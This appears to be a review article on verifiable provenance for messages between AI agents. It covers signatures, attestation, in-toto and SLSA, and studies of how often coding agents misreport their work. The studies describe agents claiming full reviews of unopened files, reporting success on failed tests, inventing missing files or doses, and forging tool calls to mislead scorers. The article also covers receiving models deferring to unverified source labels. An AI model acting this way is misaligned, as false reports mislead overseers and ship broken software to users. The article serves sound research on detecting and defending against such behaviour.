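# Verifiable provenance and evidence formats in communication between automated AI components

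## Claims, evidence and the tools for checking them

Software built from several AI components depends on messages in which the components report to one another what they have done. A statement in such a message is a claim, and a claim backed only by the sender's word is a self-report. Evidence is material sent with a claim that the receiver can check without trusting the sender's word. Provenance is the record of what produced a piece of data, from which inputs and through which steps. Verifiable provenance is the practice of attaching evidence to these messages. Most of the methods come from cryptography, program verification and the security of software builds, but the sender is now often a language model, which writes fluent and sometimes wrong reports of its own work.

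### What passes between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action. The model only produces text. To run a test suite, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments (a shell command, for instance). Ordinary code around the model reads the request, runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. When the work is done, the model writes a summary the same way it writes all its other text, and nothing in the program forces the summary to match what the tool returned.

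In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents split a job, and the output of one becomes the input of the next. The receiving agent typically gets a plain-language message, perhaps with some structured fields and files, but not the sender's tool outputs unless someone has arranged to include them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how agents find and message each other, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a model connects to tools and data. Neither gives the receiver a way to check a statement about what the sender did independently of the sender. Ghosh (2026) points this out in *PCM* and proposes a protocol that would provide one.

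Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug in a company's payments library and sends a release agent the message "all tests pass". The release agent can publish the library to customers and must decide whether to do so.

The message could be false for several reasons. The coding agent may never have run the tests, or it may have reported success even though they failed. Instructions planted in a web page or file that the agent read may have steered it (a prompt injection), or another process may have sent the message in the agent's name. Such errors matter more in a pipeline than in a single program because, as Ghosh points out, once one agent accepts a false claim, every agent downstream takes it as a premise.

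If the test suite is quick and the same environment is available, rerunning the tests is the simplest way for the release agent to check the result, and cryptography adds little. But a suite can take hours or need credentials that the release agent should not have. Some events also do not repeat, such as a manager's approval or the page a website served at two o'clock.

### Four questions about one message

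A receiver in this position may need to determine who sent the message, what was done, what the result was, and whether that result still holds.

Existing security tools are good at establishing who sent a message. An encrypted connection with certificates on both sides does this, and so does a signature on the web request. If the release agent runs such a check and it succeeds, the check confirms that the message came from the coding agent and not from an impostor. The release agent can then apply the coding agent's permissions and attribute any later problem to it. But as Ghosh writes, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie," so the check doesn't show whether the coding agent's claim about the tests is true.

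An agent's claim may not make clear what was done. "All tests" might mean the full suite or only the one folder that the model judged relevant. Labels don't resolve the ambiguity when the agent chooses them. Ghosh describes a person approving a tool call that the agent had named "refund-81-approved", though the call may only have read a file. To establish what was done, a receiver needs the command itself, with its arguments and the version of the code it ran on.

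The result needs separate evidence, because a record that the right command started does not show how it ended. For a test run, the result would be the exit code (the number a program returns when it stops, where zero conventionally means success), preferably with a list of the tests that passed, failed or never ran.

It also matters whether evidence is fresh, meaning that it still describes the present state. If the test suite passed at 10:00 and the coding agent edited a file at 10:05, the record of the pass is genuine but is a poor reason to ship the code. Ghosh's protocol explicitly doesn't cover freshness. Its claims establish that an event happened, but not that its outcome still holds. In a benchmark that Ghosh built to attack the protocol, the only false messages that got through were ones in which the sender cited a real pass from before the code changed and the suite began to fail.

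### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every scheme for answering these questions.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single character of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. If the coding agent reports the hash of the code it tested, the release agent can hash the code it is about to publish and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the code is the same, but not who computed the hash, since anyone can compute one.

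A message authentication code adds a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares tags. A match proves that someone who holds the key made the tag for exactly this message. This lets the two parties rule out outsiders, but it cannot prove to anyone else who sent the message, because the receiver holds the same key and could have made the tag itself. An auditor who later needs to know whether the coding agent sent "all tests pass" cannot tell from the tag.

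A digital signature removes that limit by using two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make one. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. According to the US federal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later.

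Suppose the coding agent sends a signed message containing the hash of the code and the words "all tests pass", and the release agent verifies the signature and the hash. These checks establish who made the claim and which version of the code it is about, but not whether the tests ran. A signature lets the recipient verify a claim's origin after it has crossed a network. Whether it is also evidence that the claim is true depends on who held the private key and what that party could observe.

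### Who attests, who verifies and who decides

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that something ran or is true. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for the parties. They wrote it mainly for devices, where special hardware provides evidence of what software a machine has loaded, but the roles fit agents too. The attester produces evidence, the verifier appraises it against a policy and issues a result, and the relying party (the receiver) uses that result to decide what to do.

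The attester that Birkholz and colleagues describe has two parts: a target environment, which is examined, and an attesting environment, which collects facts about the target and normally signs them. They require a collection method under which the target cannot falsify what the attesting environment observes. In the running example, the target is the coding agent with its workspace, and the attesting environment could be a test service that runs the suite on a separate machine and signs the outcome with its own key. The service produces an independent record, meaning a record of an event by a party that the reporting agent cannot control. If the signing key is in the coding agent's own process, the same program is both observer and observed, and the attestation is only a signed self-report.

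Their document uses "evidence" more loosely than the definition above. It means any set of claims that an attester submits for appraisal, before anyone has judged whether the claims are credible.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the coding agent sends the evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it to the release agent. The release agent then has to understand only the format of the result, and the coding agent can reuse the result with other receivers. But because the coding agent can also store the result and present it later, the receiver has to check more carefully that it is recent. In the background-check model, the release agent receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses.

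One entity may hold several roles, and the release agent's own software can act as verifier. That software should be ordinary code, because a few lines that call a cryptographic library can correctly determine whether a signature is valid, while a language model may give a plausible but wrong answer. Verification code that also blocks the next step until the required evidence has passed the check is called a gate.

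### Proof-carrying code

The idea that a message should carry its own justification is about thirty years old. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, asked how the kernel, the core of an operating system, could safely run a program from an untrusted source. One existing approach was for a trusted person or compiler to sign the code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls that weak because it depends on "personal authority", and trusted people and the compilers they write make mistakes and are occasionally malicious.

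Their alternative requires the code's producer to prove that the code is safe. The kernel first publishes a safety policy. For example, the kernel might keep a table in which each user process has a tag and a data word. The policy could let a process's code read both, write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and access no other entry. A fixed procedure then goes through the program from the last instruction to the first. For each memory access, it adds the condition that the address must be readable (for a read) or writable (for a write) at that point. The result is a single logical formula that, if true, means the program never breaks the policy. The producer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The kernel derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof is valid for that formula.

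Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the checker can be small, and the kernel's designers have to trust only that checker and their own policy. Most changes to the code or the proof make the check fail, and any altered program that passes is still safe. Necula and Lee tried the method on network packet filters, short programs that decide which incoming data to keep. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language. Validation took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done once. The filters then ran without further safety checks, faster than filters made by the rival methods they compared. Producing the proofs was the hard part. They were generated automatically for these filters, but Necula and Lee said that proof generation cannot be fully automated in general.

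Ghosh takes both the name and the division of labour from this work: the sender assembles the justification, and the receiver runs a small checker. The analogy is limited because logic can derive from a program's text that it never writes to a forbidden address, but not that a test service ran a suite on Tuesday morning. The second claim is about a past event, which someone must have observed. In Ghosh's protocol, the "proof" is therefore a record of the event made by a party other than the agent and kept in a log that the agent cannot write to. Necula and Lee needed neither cryptography nor a trusted outsider. Claims about events require both, and someone must decide whom to trust as recorder.

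### Build records: in-toto and SLSA

People who secure software builds had worked on that problem for years before agents arrived. Source code goes through many steps before it reaches a customer's machine as a package, and an attacker who controls any one of them can alter the product. Securing each step separately does not protect the software as it passes from one step to the next. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers sent Linux Mint users a modified disk image even though every package in it was signed.

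Their framework, in-toto, works with two kinds of signed file. The project's owner writes a layout, which lists the steps, the keys allowed to sign for each step, the rules for what may go in and come out, and an expiry date. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of it with the inputs, the outputs and what the authors call byproducts: the printed output, the error messages and the return value. Their own example of a byproduct is a unit-test run that returns a non-zero code because a test failed. Before installing, the customer's software checks that

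- the owner signed the layout and it has not expired;
- every step has enough records, signed with the right keys;
- the files that left one step are the files that entered the next.

The last check would catch a coding agent that tested one version and handed over another. in-toto has since added a dedicated format for test results, with fields for the overall result, the configuration and the names of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed.

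In the 2019 design, the party that performs a step also signs the record of it. This is a weakness here because, if that party is the coding agent, the release agent receives a well-specified self-report. The layout lets an owner require several parties to perform the same step and agree, which helps if they are independent.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification, now at version 1.2. It separates the tenant, an untrusted user who defines the build steps, from the control plane, the part of the build platform that starts each build and writes its provenance. Three build levels define how far a consumer can rely on that provenance. Level 1 requires only that provenance exist, not that it be authentic or accurate. Level 2 requires a hosted platform whose control plane generates the provenance in a form that consumers can authenticate, normally by a signature.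 Level 3 also requires that the environment running the tenant's steps have no access to the signing key, and that builds be unable to influence one another. Even at Level 3, the tenant may supply one important part of the provenance, the names and hashes of the output files.

A consumer starts from a list of platforms it trusts, each up to a stated level. It checks the signature, confirms that the hash in the provenance matches the package, and compares the source repository and build parameters with the values it expects. SLSA recommends rejecting any parameter the checker does not recognise. This saves effort because people closely examine only a few platforms by hand, and software then checks any number of packages.

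In the running example, the coding agent is the tenant. It can request a test run and write the test script, but the platform runs the script and signs the outcome. Ghosh applies the same rule to single claims. A claim can count as proven because of a result from a service outside the agent, but never because of one from the agent's own process.

The rule moves trust to the platform. The SLSA specification states that Level 3 does not cover a compromised platform, for instance one with a malicious insider, and that no level measures code quality. SLSA provenance describes how a package was built, so a separate record, such as the in-toto one, is needed to show whether the tests passed. Even an uncompromised platform runs what the tenant gives it. If the coding agent can edit the test runner's configuration, it can switch off the failing tests, and the platform will sign an accurate record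 of a pass that is only weak evidence that the code works.

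## How often agents misreport their own work

Collecting evidence takes time and infrastructure, so anyone building a pipeline like the one above needs to know how often a self-report without evidence is wrong. Several research groups measured this between December 2025 and October 2026 and found rates from zero to nearly 100%. The rates depend mostly on what the researchers counted as a false report and whether the agent could have done the work at all.

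### Error, overstatement and deception

Suppose the coding agent writes "all tests pass" and the statement is false. The agent may have made an error. For example, when it ran the suite, a faulty configuration may have skipped the failing tests, so the suite printed a success message and nothing the agent saw contradicted its report.

The agent may instead have overstated its work by running one folder of tests and writing "all". In that case its own record does not support the claim, and anyone who has both can see the mismatch without guessing at the cause, which could be a detail lost in a long session, a habit from training, or something worse.

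A misreport is deception only if the agent in some sense represented the claim as false and made it because the receiver would believe it.

The release agent ships the same broken library whether the report is mistaken, overstated or deceptive, but the remedies differ. Better tests reduce errors, and attaching the tool output exposes overstatement. An agent that deceives may also forge the output, so the receiver needs an independent record to guard against deception.

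### Complete reviews of unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overstatement by agents on work they could have finished. They wrote five file-review tasks. One, which is close to the running example, was a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service with 221 source files. The others were a security audit and an infrastructure review of 100 files each, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from 519 documents. Every collection fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model they tested.

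Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in one of those programs, Claude Code. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to claim completeness.

The researchers used the transcript to determine which files the agent had touched. A script searched the recorded tool results for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as touched if it found at least one such line. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the final report beside the list of touched and untouched files and decided whether the report admitted that some files were untouched, left this out, or claimed a complete reading.

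Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either a false claim or an omission ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all runs, 35.9% ended in an explicit false claim. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

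In one release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files and told the user "I read all 221 modules". One of the 46 unopened files held a planted defect, which the report missed. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported reading all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but misleading, because compiling a file does not show the model its contents and 85 files went unread. A signed record of the compile step would have confirmed the statement without revealing the unread files.

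Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but a reader could tell from their reports that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues also had six of the models repeat the reviews under instructions either to do everything alone or to hand substantial parts to subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and directs. Required delegation raised the share of planted defects that the reports caught from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among incomplete runs, however, the share of reports that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. That is fair for the incomplete runs, but their number fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Counted over all runs, which is what a receiver would care about, misleading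 reports fell from 46% to 30.5%.

These rates come from demanding reviews. The team spread the evidence over many connected files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The judge's reliability is a smaller concern. It gave the same label in all eight repeats for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it is consistent but not whether a human reader would agree with it.

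### Success reported on failed tasks

Coding agents usually report outcomes as well as actions. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared agents' success claims with outcomes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of script-graded professional tasks. Five agents each attempted 108 tasks, and the researchers could rerun the grading script on the saved output for 97 of these tasks. They counted a false completion claim when the agent's last message claimed success but the rerun showed a failure. A GPT-5.5 judge, by a majority of three votes, then dropped cases in which the agent's words did not actually contradict the outcome.

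Across 97 tasks, Claude Opus 5 made 17 false claims, Gemini 3.6 Flash made 27, Muse Spark 1.2 made 35, GPT-5.6 Sol made 40 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 55. Three newer agents made fewer false claims on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 4, Claude Opus 5.5 made 6 and Grok 4.7 made 13.

Sediqin and colleagues then applied the method to Terminal-Bench, where tests check the state of a computer after the agent has worked on it. Every task either passes or fails, so their counts can be used to calculate both the share of failures that the agent reported as successes and the share of success reports that were false. The release agent needs the second figure when it receives a message saying "all tests pass". The last column below is estimated from the published counts, assuming that every run that passed also claimed success.

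| Model | Failed on re-grading (of 64 tasks) | Failures reported as success | Success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | 14 (58%) | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 (31%) | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 (47%) | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 32 (63%) | 71% |

Claude Fable 5.1 misreported nearly twice as large a share of its failures as GPT-6.1 Sol, but it failed less often, so its success reports were about equally reliable. The newer model in each family misreported less often than its predecessor, but with so few runs, only the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically clear. The runs also came from public leaderboard entries, so the settings around the models differed.

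A report of success can be true and still conceal how the agent reached its answer. On Agents' Last Exam, the researchers traced where each correct answer value came from. They concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not done the required work in 10% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, usually because the value did not appear in any executed output or in anything the agent had read. When they ran 50 of the tasks five times each, the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived every check.

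### Tasks that nobody could complete

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2, on 200 tasks that were impossible to complete. The tasks covered fields such as medicine, law and economics, and each contained an obstacle: a broken file reader, a file without the needed information, or a download that could not work. A report counted as deceptive if it implied more success than the run supported. Because the researchers had set the obstacles, they knew that the task had failed, and a GPT-5 judge only had to check whether the answer mentioned the failure or disclosed another source.

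When the file reader was broken, the models answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5% of tasks, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the agent could not open the requested file but a similarly named one was available, 53.6% of answers used that file without saying so. When the agent had to download a file that did not exist, it made one up and saved it in 45.0% of cases. Agents that labelled made-up content as synthetic counted as honest. In one logged case, a search for the dose of a drug printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose.

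The form of the request had a large effect. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When this requirement was removed, the share of answers that concealed the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, and fell by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for the other two models in this experiment. An agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D cannot report that the file would not open. The same presumably applies to messages between agents that permit only "pass" or "fail" as results. Explicitly telling the agent not to guess and to report anomalies lowered rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

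*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents each of its 1,532 tasks in two versions with the same facts. The neutral version gives routine instructions, and the induced version adds a threat, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflicting demand. The tasks cover tool use, coding, and long workflows in which new facts arrive midway, and some include tool failures with explicit error messages. The paper defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation through false or misleading statements or actions. Each agent receives the relevant facts, and a Claude Fable 5 judge compares its conduct with them. On a sample of 100 cases, the judge agreed with human volunteers 97% of the time.

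Averaged over nine models, misreporting rates under neutral conditions were 9.8% for tool use, 9.7% for coding and 31.3% for long workflows. Inducements raised them to 51.3%, 37.3% and 87.0%. A model's neutral rate was a poor predictor of its rate under inducement. In long workflows, for example, Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6%. Coding had the lowest average under inducement, which the researchers tentatively attribute to executable tests that expose gaps between claimed and actual results.

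In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) reused the obstructed tasks of Guo and colleagues and added counterparts in which every tool worked. They ran three open-weight models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, and inspected the reports from obstructed tasks by hand. They counted a report as unfaithful if it claimed or strongly implied completion that the run did not support, and labelled 940 of 3,210 runs unfaithful, about 29%. They were collecting training data for a detector and kept resampling until honest and unfaithful runs were as balanced as possible, so the 29% does not estimate how often the models misreport.

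### From obstructed tasks to ordinary work

Guo and colleagues measured how often an agent hides a failure once failure is certain. A release agent cannot tell from a success message whether the job failed, so it also has to account for how often jobs fail.

If an agent hides 62.5% of its failures and reports its successes correctly, the proportion of its success messages that are false rises with its failure rate. If 5 of 100 test runs fail because of a broken tool, the release agent gets about 98 success messages, of which 3 (3%) are false. If 50 runs fail, it gets about 81 success messages, of which 31 (38%) are false.

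Obstructed tasks also differ from ordinary failures in ways that arithmetic can't correct for. In ordinary work, an agent whose file reader breaks can often write a short script to get the content and truthfully report success. Guo and colleagues blocked this workaround, as anyone studying concealment has to.

The artificial setting can also lower the rate. In DecepEval, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same tool-use tasks with up to four inducements combined. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many runs contained safety warnings, and the researchers suggest that the model recognised the heavier manipulation more easily.

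Long, tedious jobs, such as running a full regression suite or reviewing a large code change, produce failures even when nobody has broken a tool. The reviews that Smyth and colleagues set were feasible, but agents left most of them unfinished.

### What the designs can tell about motive

No study here observes an intention. They differ in how many innocent explanations they exclude.

Comparing a success claim with a grader's verdict rules out the fewest innocent explanations. The agent never sees the reference answer, so it may sincerely believe a wrong result. Sediqin and colleagues call confirmed cases lies, but say the label means only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it was. They also sort the cases by severity. A "hard" case involves a concrete defect, such as a missing output file. In a typical "soft" case, the agent wrote that all checks passed although its own numbers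 were already below the required level. The soft cases may reveal more about motive, because the agent had evidence that contradicted its claim. They make up 29 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 55 false claims and very few of the other models'.

Smyth and colleagues check an agent's claim against its own tool results, so a mismatch can still come from a lapse but not from a mistaken belief about the outside world. In a follow-up, they gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the step in its correct form, as if reading the proof it expected, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and never verified the one it was given. On this reading, the model reported work it had not done, but it does not seem to have been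 deliberately deceptive.

Misreports on the obstructed tasks are harder to excuse, since the agent's context often contained an error message shortly before the confident answer. Even so, Guo and colleagues' definition is based on comparing a report with a run, without reference to belief or purpose. In MCAIR, Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" for this reason and use "completion unfaithfulness" instead. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it identified unfaithful runs somewhat better than the best judge model that read the text. The activations therefore carry some information about the mismatch, but the classifier may partly be detecting that a tool had failed, because every unfaithful run came from an obstructed task.

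DecepEval comes closest to separating motive from incompetence because it pairs versions of each task with and without an inducement. A model that cannot do a task should fail in both versions, so a jump in failures under inducement must come from the added text. The jump is harder to interpret. In one example, a department requires a claims assessor to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies misleads somebody, but it may be obeying an instruction rather than pursuing its own aim.

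The best evidence of deliberate deception comes from a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts, so the forged calls were probably meant to mislead whoever checked them.

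### Ten announced fixes on a live platform

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines a case very close to the running example. On AITRAP, a live platform where AI agents work on shared problems, a coordinating account called azone_god announces repairs to the platform's code. From 179 announcements, the researchers extracted the ten repairs they could check in the source files. Their main check was whether the file named in the announcement contained the announced protective code. Four of the ten failed, and the researchers conclude that nobody should trust such claims without independent verification.

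Their own breakdown of the four failures is much milder:

- In one case, the code was in a file of the right name, in a directory outside the search.
- In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one named.
- In the last case, the code was in the search area, in the named file among others. The researchers cannot reproduce the failing verdict and put it down to a rule that they did not document.

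So the paper never shows that the code was missing, although its abstract raises the possibility that a fix "does not exist at all".

Their timestamp test is worse. It requires that the named file was last modified at or after the announcement, and three of the ten claims failed it. An honest agent fixes the code before announcing the fix, so a coding agent that edits a file at 10:00, tests it and announces the repair at 10:05 would fail. A claim about a repair that was never made would pass if somebody edited the file for another reason a week later. A usable test would search the version history for a change between the bug report and the announcement.

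The finding that still holds is that some announcements did not correctly identify where the repair was. Two named the wrong file, and two others gave too little detail for anyone to look the repair up. A receiver relying only on the announcement could not have found the repair in at least four cases out of ten. The researchers cannot say whether the two wrong filenames mean that the repair went into the wrong file or that the announcement misnamed the right one. They also ran none of the code, so the presence of a protective pattern does not show that it works.

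These ten cases don't belong in a count of model misreports. The paper discloses that the human author operates the azone_god account, and the same two people ran the checks. The study is more useful as a warning to whoever writes the release agent's verification code. A script that searched only the named file would have rejected at least two repairs whose code was present. If the announcements had included a hash of each changed file, the search would have been unnecessary.

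### Figures from everyday use

Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues (2026), who looked for misalignment in 20,574 ordinary sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they found. Misreporting is therefore a large part of what goes wrong, but the share of sessions with a false report also depends on how common misalignment episodes are. If one session in ten contained a single episode, about 2% of sessions would contain a false report. If every session contained one, about 23% would.

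AI companies now look for the behaviour too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards (the safety documents published with a model), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They also report that OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training in which graders rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

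Training models on impossible tasks seems to work unevenly as a remedy. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5, whose system card describes measures against deception, never concealed the problem when the file it had to download did not exist, but concealed the failure in 62.5% of tasks when the file reader was broken. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, released after the o3 work, and found that they misled the reader in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. The training may teach a model to admit that it could not do something without teaching it to admit that it stopped early.

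Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges a further problem, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

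## How receiving models respond to source labels and format

A false report does harm only if the receiver acts on it. When the coding agent writes "all tests pass", the release agent's model also reads what comes with the claim, such as a stated source, a citation, a confident tone or JSON (a text format for structured data). Several groups of researchers have varied only these features while keeping the claim the same. Most of the models they tested changed their answers, often when the original answer was correct.

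### The same answer from different sources

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note endorsing a wrong answer. The strongest note began "According to the verified source", though the prompt contained no evidence of any verification. It made every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro abandon between 45% and 88% of the answers it otherwise got right.

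The effect depended on how strongly the note was worded. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" note changed the most, though both named the same wrong answer. A placebo note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers. *Who Endorsed It?* reports a similar hierarchy from 2026 experiments that varied the endorser's expertise over four levels in scientific, legal and medical tasks.

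Most models deferred less to a user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. That comparison changes both the source and the tone, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". In a cleaner version, the prompt attributed an identical quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user, naming the speaker first. A gap of 20 to 50 percentage points remained in the three models tested this way.

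Kumar and Chopra also edited the models' internal activations. In those three models, removing the component linked to source endorsement cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the component linked to user endorsement cut it by at most 11. These results suggest that training models not to agree with users too readily, as developers already do, may do little to reduce deference to sources. A release agent that resists a pushy user could therefore still accept the claim "verified by the test service".

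Tool output gets extra weight too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the effect mathematically. Suppose a model has to compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y before the report, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Their formula is

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

where φ(y) is zero for every answer except the reported one, and w is the weight that the model's first opinion keeps. A receiver that follows Bayes' rule has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, and it was lower when a tool supplied the value than when a user stated it.

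Suppose the model at first favours 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, and the report multiplies the odds of 137 by 10. With w = 1, the model still favours 127 by 10 to 1. With w = 0.4, its initial odds shrink to about 6.3 to 1, so the same report makes 137 the more likely answer. Identical tool output can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model's initial answer was more likely to be right.

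Models built for agent work may be more exposed to instructions that arrive through tools. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), a security study of ten models, compared instructions sent through a tool channel with the same instructions in ordinary chat. Models tuned for agent work discounted the tool-channel instructions less than general-purpose models did.

None of these experiments attributes a claim to a peer agent reporting its own work, so their effect sizes don't transfer directly to the release agent. They also mostly use questions the model could answer unaided. The release agent starts with no answer of its own about whether a test suite passed, so it has less basis for rejecting a false report.

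### Citations, wrappers and JSON

Adding a citation to a claim also changes models' answers, but it doesn't always make them more likely to accept the claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models, most of them small, on true and false claims paired with real and invented citations. Averaged over all claims, adding any citation raised the error rate. The worst combination in every model was a true claim with an invented citation, which raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points.

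With invented citations, the models more often denied true claims. The researchers attribute this to deference to authority, but a model that deferred to a citation would accept the claim it supports. In three of the seven models (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini), invented citations also reduced errors on false claims by roughly 7 to 14 points. Together, these results suggest that the three models became more sceptical of whatever claim the citation accompanied. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims.

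The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference, but the placement of the citation did. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats in five models, and giving only a surname and year was the safest in six. The safest and riskiest formats differed by 4 to 17 points.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied the container in which a claim arrives. Claude Opus 5 had to name the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if the conversation gave it too little information. The conversation omitted the official assignment but included a code, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, planted in one of several places. One of these was a tool result whose wrapper of ten metadata fields marked the record as "unchecked".

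| Where the code appeared | Wrong code adopted | Right code adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |

The warning did not reduce adoption of wrong codes, but adoption of right ones fell sharply. The trial was small, and because it added all ten fields at once, it cannot show which ones had an effect. Still, it gives no reason to expect that labeling a claim "unchecked" will protect a receiver.

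The tool result's advantage over the assistant's message recurred four days later, at 7 of 24 against 0 of 24. It disappeared in a third study, where Bronder compared the tool result with plain JSON instead. The prompt announced both records in advance, and both appeared in the final user message. The model adopted the wrong code from the JSON in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool result in 57 of 60, so it did not need the tool channel to adopt the code. The model may rely on whatever record the prompt tells it to consult, since the first two studies had told it to retrieve the record in the tool result.

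The record was the only information the model had, so adopting the code was not clearly a mistake. This makes the task a closer match for the release agent than trivia is. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that looked up the official assignment. The model called it in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 wrong codes. The prompt had invited it to check, and the tool was always right, but the result suggests that access to an independent record can matter more than how the claim is presented.

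### Models that check other models' work

A pipeline's designer might respond by having a model inspect the coding agent's work before the release agent acts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well models do this. In each of the 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench, a judge model decides whether an agent's output meets a single requirement. Human annotators supplied the correct labels.

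The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that the judge marked as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marked as unmet. Guessing scores 50. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports (94.7) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding runs (89.4). Trained human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as the annotators.

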